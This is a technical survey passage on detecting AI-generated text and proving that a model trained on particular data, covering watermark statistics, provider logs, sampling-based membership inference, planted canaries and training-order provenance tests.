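In one of their examples, $\gamma$ is 0.25 and the text has 36 tokens. The expected number of green tokens is 9, but the text has 28, so $z$ is 7.3. An exact calculation puts the chance of at least 28 green tokens in unmarked text at about one in 20 billion. (They report a smaller figure, $6\times10^{-14}$, which comes from a normal approximation.)

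The watermark test doesn't use the model's probabilities, so the low log-loss of the US Constitution doesn't make a person's copy of it more likely to contain extra green tokens. Repeated phrases could still produce an excess of green tokens by chance, because the same pair of tokens always gets the same color. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

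But recited text is difficult to mark. If two tokens are equally likely and only one is green, a $\delta$ of 2 raises the green token's probability from 0.5 to 0.88. If the model instead gives a red token a probability of 0.99, and the remaining 0.01 is split evenly between the lists, the red token's probability falls only to 0.96. The model would therefore recite a memorized passage almost unchanged, with hardly any extra green tokens.

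The experiments fit this calculation. With a threshold of $z=4$, which wrongly flags about 3 human texts in 100,000, the test detected 98.4% of 200-token outputs from a small model. The sequences it missed typically contained human text that the model had memorized. A positive result is therefore strong evidence of generation, but text without a detectable watermark could be either memorized or generated. Some post-trained models' replies have very low entropy, which should make them harder to watermark as well.

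A watermark can also show that one model trained on another's output. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on question-and-answer pairs that another model had written. They then fed watermarked text to the fine-tuned model and tested whether its predictions favored tokens that were green under the other model's key. When only 5% of the fine-tuning text had a watermark, the test detected this preference with a p-value below $10^{-5}$.

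Similarity between the two models' writing could not explain this result, because a model that never trained on watermarked text would not be expected to favor a random list of tokens. The p-value is valid only if the test counts each combination of tokens once and ignores combinations already in the model's context, because the model could copy the pattern from there. The signal is also weak. Sander and colleagues scored up to millions of tokens, and the ordinary watermark test was ineffective on the fine-tuned model's output.

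But someone can train a model to write watermarked text. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) demonstrates this and warns that an attacker could use such a model to make harmful text appear to come from a particular provider. A watermark also helps only if the generator applied one, and anyone who runs an open model can generate text without one.

### Logs of generated text

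A provider can also store everything its models write and search those records for the text. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) recommends this kind of search for catching generated text that users have reworded to avoid detection. If a distinctive museum description appears in the provider's log a day before a student submits it, the provider has good evidence that its model wrote the description, whatever its log-loss.

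Logs can also help when a model recites memorized text. Neither a search of the training data nor a watermark can reliably distinguish a student who copied a famous speech from a book from one who got it from a chatbot. If the logs show that the chatbot produced the speech for the student's account shortly before the submission, that would support the chatbot explanation. A match under any other account would be weak evidence, because many users may have asked for the same speech.

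If the log contains no match, the text may have come from another provider's model or from an open model on someone's own computer. Outsiders also must trust the provider to search its log and report the result honestly.

Stored outputs also make the test for training on watermarked text more powerful. When Sander and colleagues assumed that 0.1% of the provider's stored text had gone into the other model's fine-tuning data, the typical p-value was about $10^{-6}$. When they assumed 10%, it was below $10^{-30}$. A provider that suspects a particular customer can search only that customer's outputs.

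### Comparing a text with sampled continuations

Outsiders usually have neither the training data nor the logs, and many commercial models don't reveal their probabilities. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses only the text a model writes. The attack gives the model the first half of a document, samples 50 or 100 continuations, and measures how much of the real second half appears in each one, counting only runs of words above a minimum length. If the real ending has ten words and a sample contains two separate runs from it, one of four words and one of three, the coverage is 0.7. High coverage counts as evidence that the model was trained on the document.

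The attack doesn't query the model for probabilities, but its samples come from the same distribution that log-loss measures. Kaneko, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling-based Pseudo-Likelihood for Membership Inference Attacks*, point out that the share of samples identical to a given text converges to the model's probability for that text. If the probability is 0.05, about five samples in a hundred will match the text. Partial overlap is a different quantity, but the same distribution determines it. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) explicitly estimates the likelihood by sampling the model's next word many times at each position.

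One method of detecting machine-written text is almost the same. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) describes *DNA-GPT*, a detector proposed by Yang, Cheng and colleagues that cuts a text at the midpoint, has a model regenerate the second half and compares the two versions. High overlap counts as evidence that the text is machine-written. An investigator who finds high overlap could therefore conclude that the model trained on the text or that it generated it, depending on whether the test was meant to detect memorization or machine generation.

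The ambiguity is worst for text generated at low temperature, because the model tends to repeat the same continuation. Dubois and colleagues found that a rewriting detector based on DNA-GPT worked poorly except at low temperatures or when the model sampled only from its most likely tokens. If an investigator knows that the model ran at temperature 1, high overlap over a long passage is stronger evidence of memorization, as is an unbroken run of the model's top choices.

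The attack's results on membership also depend heavily on the benchmark. One set of Wikipedia texts compares articles from before 2017 with articles from after March 2024. A harder set compares old and new versions of the same articles. The AUCs for coverage were:

| Target model | Different articles | Versions of the same article |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.67 | 0.59 |
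| LLaMA-65B | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge that the first set probably has the same date differences as earlier benchmarks, which would explain much of the drop for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On the harder set, coverage beat plain log-loss for LLaMA-65B, which had an AUC of 0.57. Sampling may therefore be a better way to use the model's distribution for membership inference, but it does not provide independent evidence.

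### Strings chosen at random before publication

Likelihood can provide valid evidence if the text that enters the training data is selected at random. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that ordinary membership inference can't support an accusation that a developer trained on particular text, because nobody can calculate its false positive rate. Calculating that rate would require retraining the model without the text, as in measurements of counterfactual memorization, and outsiders can't do this with a commercial model.

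They propose planting a random string, called a canary, in the text before publication. The publisher makes a set $\mathcal{X}$ of possible strings, draws one at random with equal chances and hides it in an article. Later, the publisher ranks all the strings by their log-loss under the model. If the published string is among the $k$ lowest, the publisher concludes that the model trained on it. If the model did not, and its training did not depend on the draw in any other way, then

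$$\text{false positive rate}\leq\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

Suppose there are only four possible codes, with these invented log-losses:

| Code | Model not trained on any code | Model trained on 583-206 |
|---|---|---|
| 123-456 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 777-000 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 583-206 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 940-317 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

A model can easily predict the code 123-456 without training on the article. If the publisher chose that code on purpose, it would rank first under such a model and falsely suggest training. If the publisher instead draws one of the four codes at random, this mistake happens only when the draw picks 123-456, which has a probability of one in four. If the draw picks 583-206 and that code ranks first, the ranking is evidence of training, with a false positive rate of 25%. With a thousand codes, the rate would be 0.1%.

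The draw is independent of how predictable the codes are, so predictability can't systematically favor the published one, even though the ranking uses log-loss and each code's log-loss has several causes. The test would work even if the target model had written all the candidates. A publisher could have the model write a thousand different closing sentences and publish one at random. All of them might have low log-losses because the model wrote them, but that would not explain why the published sentence had the lowest.

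However, publishing the text must not affect the rest of the training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling drew Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the books would still assign the published name a higher likelihood, because it trained on reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia articles about them. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest using a meaningless string that only web crawlers are likely to read, such as one hidden in a page's code.

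In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) note that developers may filter meaningless strings out of the data and that models may forget them during post-training. The researchers instead plant plausible passages about an invented entity. A single copy of a meaningless string may also have too little effect on the model, so a publisher would probably have to repeat the canary on many pages. A canary can't help with the Constitution or any other text already in circulation.

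Privacy auditors have used canaries in a similar way. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) describes inserting some random strings into the training data and withholding others for comparison. An auditor who controls the training data can do this with many strings at once.

Zhang and colleagues also accept extraction as evidence of training. If a short prompt makes a model produce a long, distinctive passage word for word, coincidence is extremely unlikely. They approximate the false positive rate as the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. This reasoning assumes that the model did not write the passage originally. A model running at temperature zero can reproduce its own earlier answer when given the same prompt, so an investigator still needs a date or another record of the passage's origin.

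### The random order of training

Developers already make another random choice when they shuffle their training data. Models remember recent training texts slightly better than earlier ones, so the shuffled order leaves a weak trace in the finished model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) uses this trace to test whether someone has built a model from another developer's model.

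The test measures the likelihood that the suspect model gives to each text in a sample of the developer's training data, then correlates these likelihoods with the texts' positions in the shuffled order. Predictable texts are as likely to come early as late, so an independently trained model should show no correlation, even if it trained on exactly the same texts. The test's p-value is therefore valid whatever the training data contains.

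The correlations were small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes them detectable. Across more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases. Subtracting a reference model's log-likelihood cut the number of tokens needed about tenfold. Here the reference only reduces noise, so the p-value remains valid even if the reference matches the target poorly, as long as the reference is independent of the shuffled order. The test also strongly suggested that the developers of one widely used Pythia model had trained it on a different version of the dataset than the documented one.

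This establishes where a model came from. Kuditipudi and colleagues developed two further tests for a text of unknown origin. The first counts the eight-token sequences that the text shares with each batch of training data and checks whether later batches have more matches. The test relies on generated text repeating phrases from the generator's training data.

*The Canary's Echo* (2025) uses the same kind of trace to infer membership when an investigator has only a collection of generated text. The investigator trains a simple model on the collection to predict each token from the few before it. If this simple model gives a canary an unusually high probability, the generator probably trained on the canary. A model's new output can therefore contain evidence of its training data.

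These traces are faint. The batch-counting test had a median p-value of 0.3 with 640,000 tokens of generated text and 0.025 with 1.28 million. The test might help estimate how much text on a social network came from a particular model, but it could not identify the author of a single essay.

The second test needs much less text. The developer repeats the last part of training several times, with the same data in a different random order each time, and compares the text's likelihood under the original model with its likelihood under these copies. The copies are exposed references that match the target almost perfectly. They should have memorized the Constitution about as well as the original did, so it should score about the same under all of them. Text that the original generated should score higher under the original than under the copies.

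Of the likelihood comparisons discussed here, this is the most direct way to separate memorized human text from the target's own output. With very small models, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. With a 7-billion-parameter model and 640 tokens, the median p-value was 0.0014, but the middle half of the results ranged from about $10^{-6}$ to 0.06. The range was this wide partly because only two copies were available. These p-values are approximate, since exact ones would require many more copies.

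The test is mainly for developers, because it requires the training data, an intermediate version of the model and the computing resources to repeat part of the training. In the small-model experiments, it also lost its power when the original model had been fine-tuned on 1% as many documents as its training run contained. If the original model recites the Constitution, the copies will predict the recitation equally well, so the developer would still need a log to show that the model produced it.
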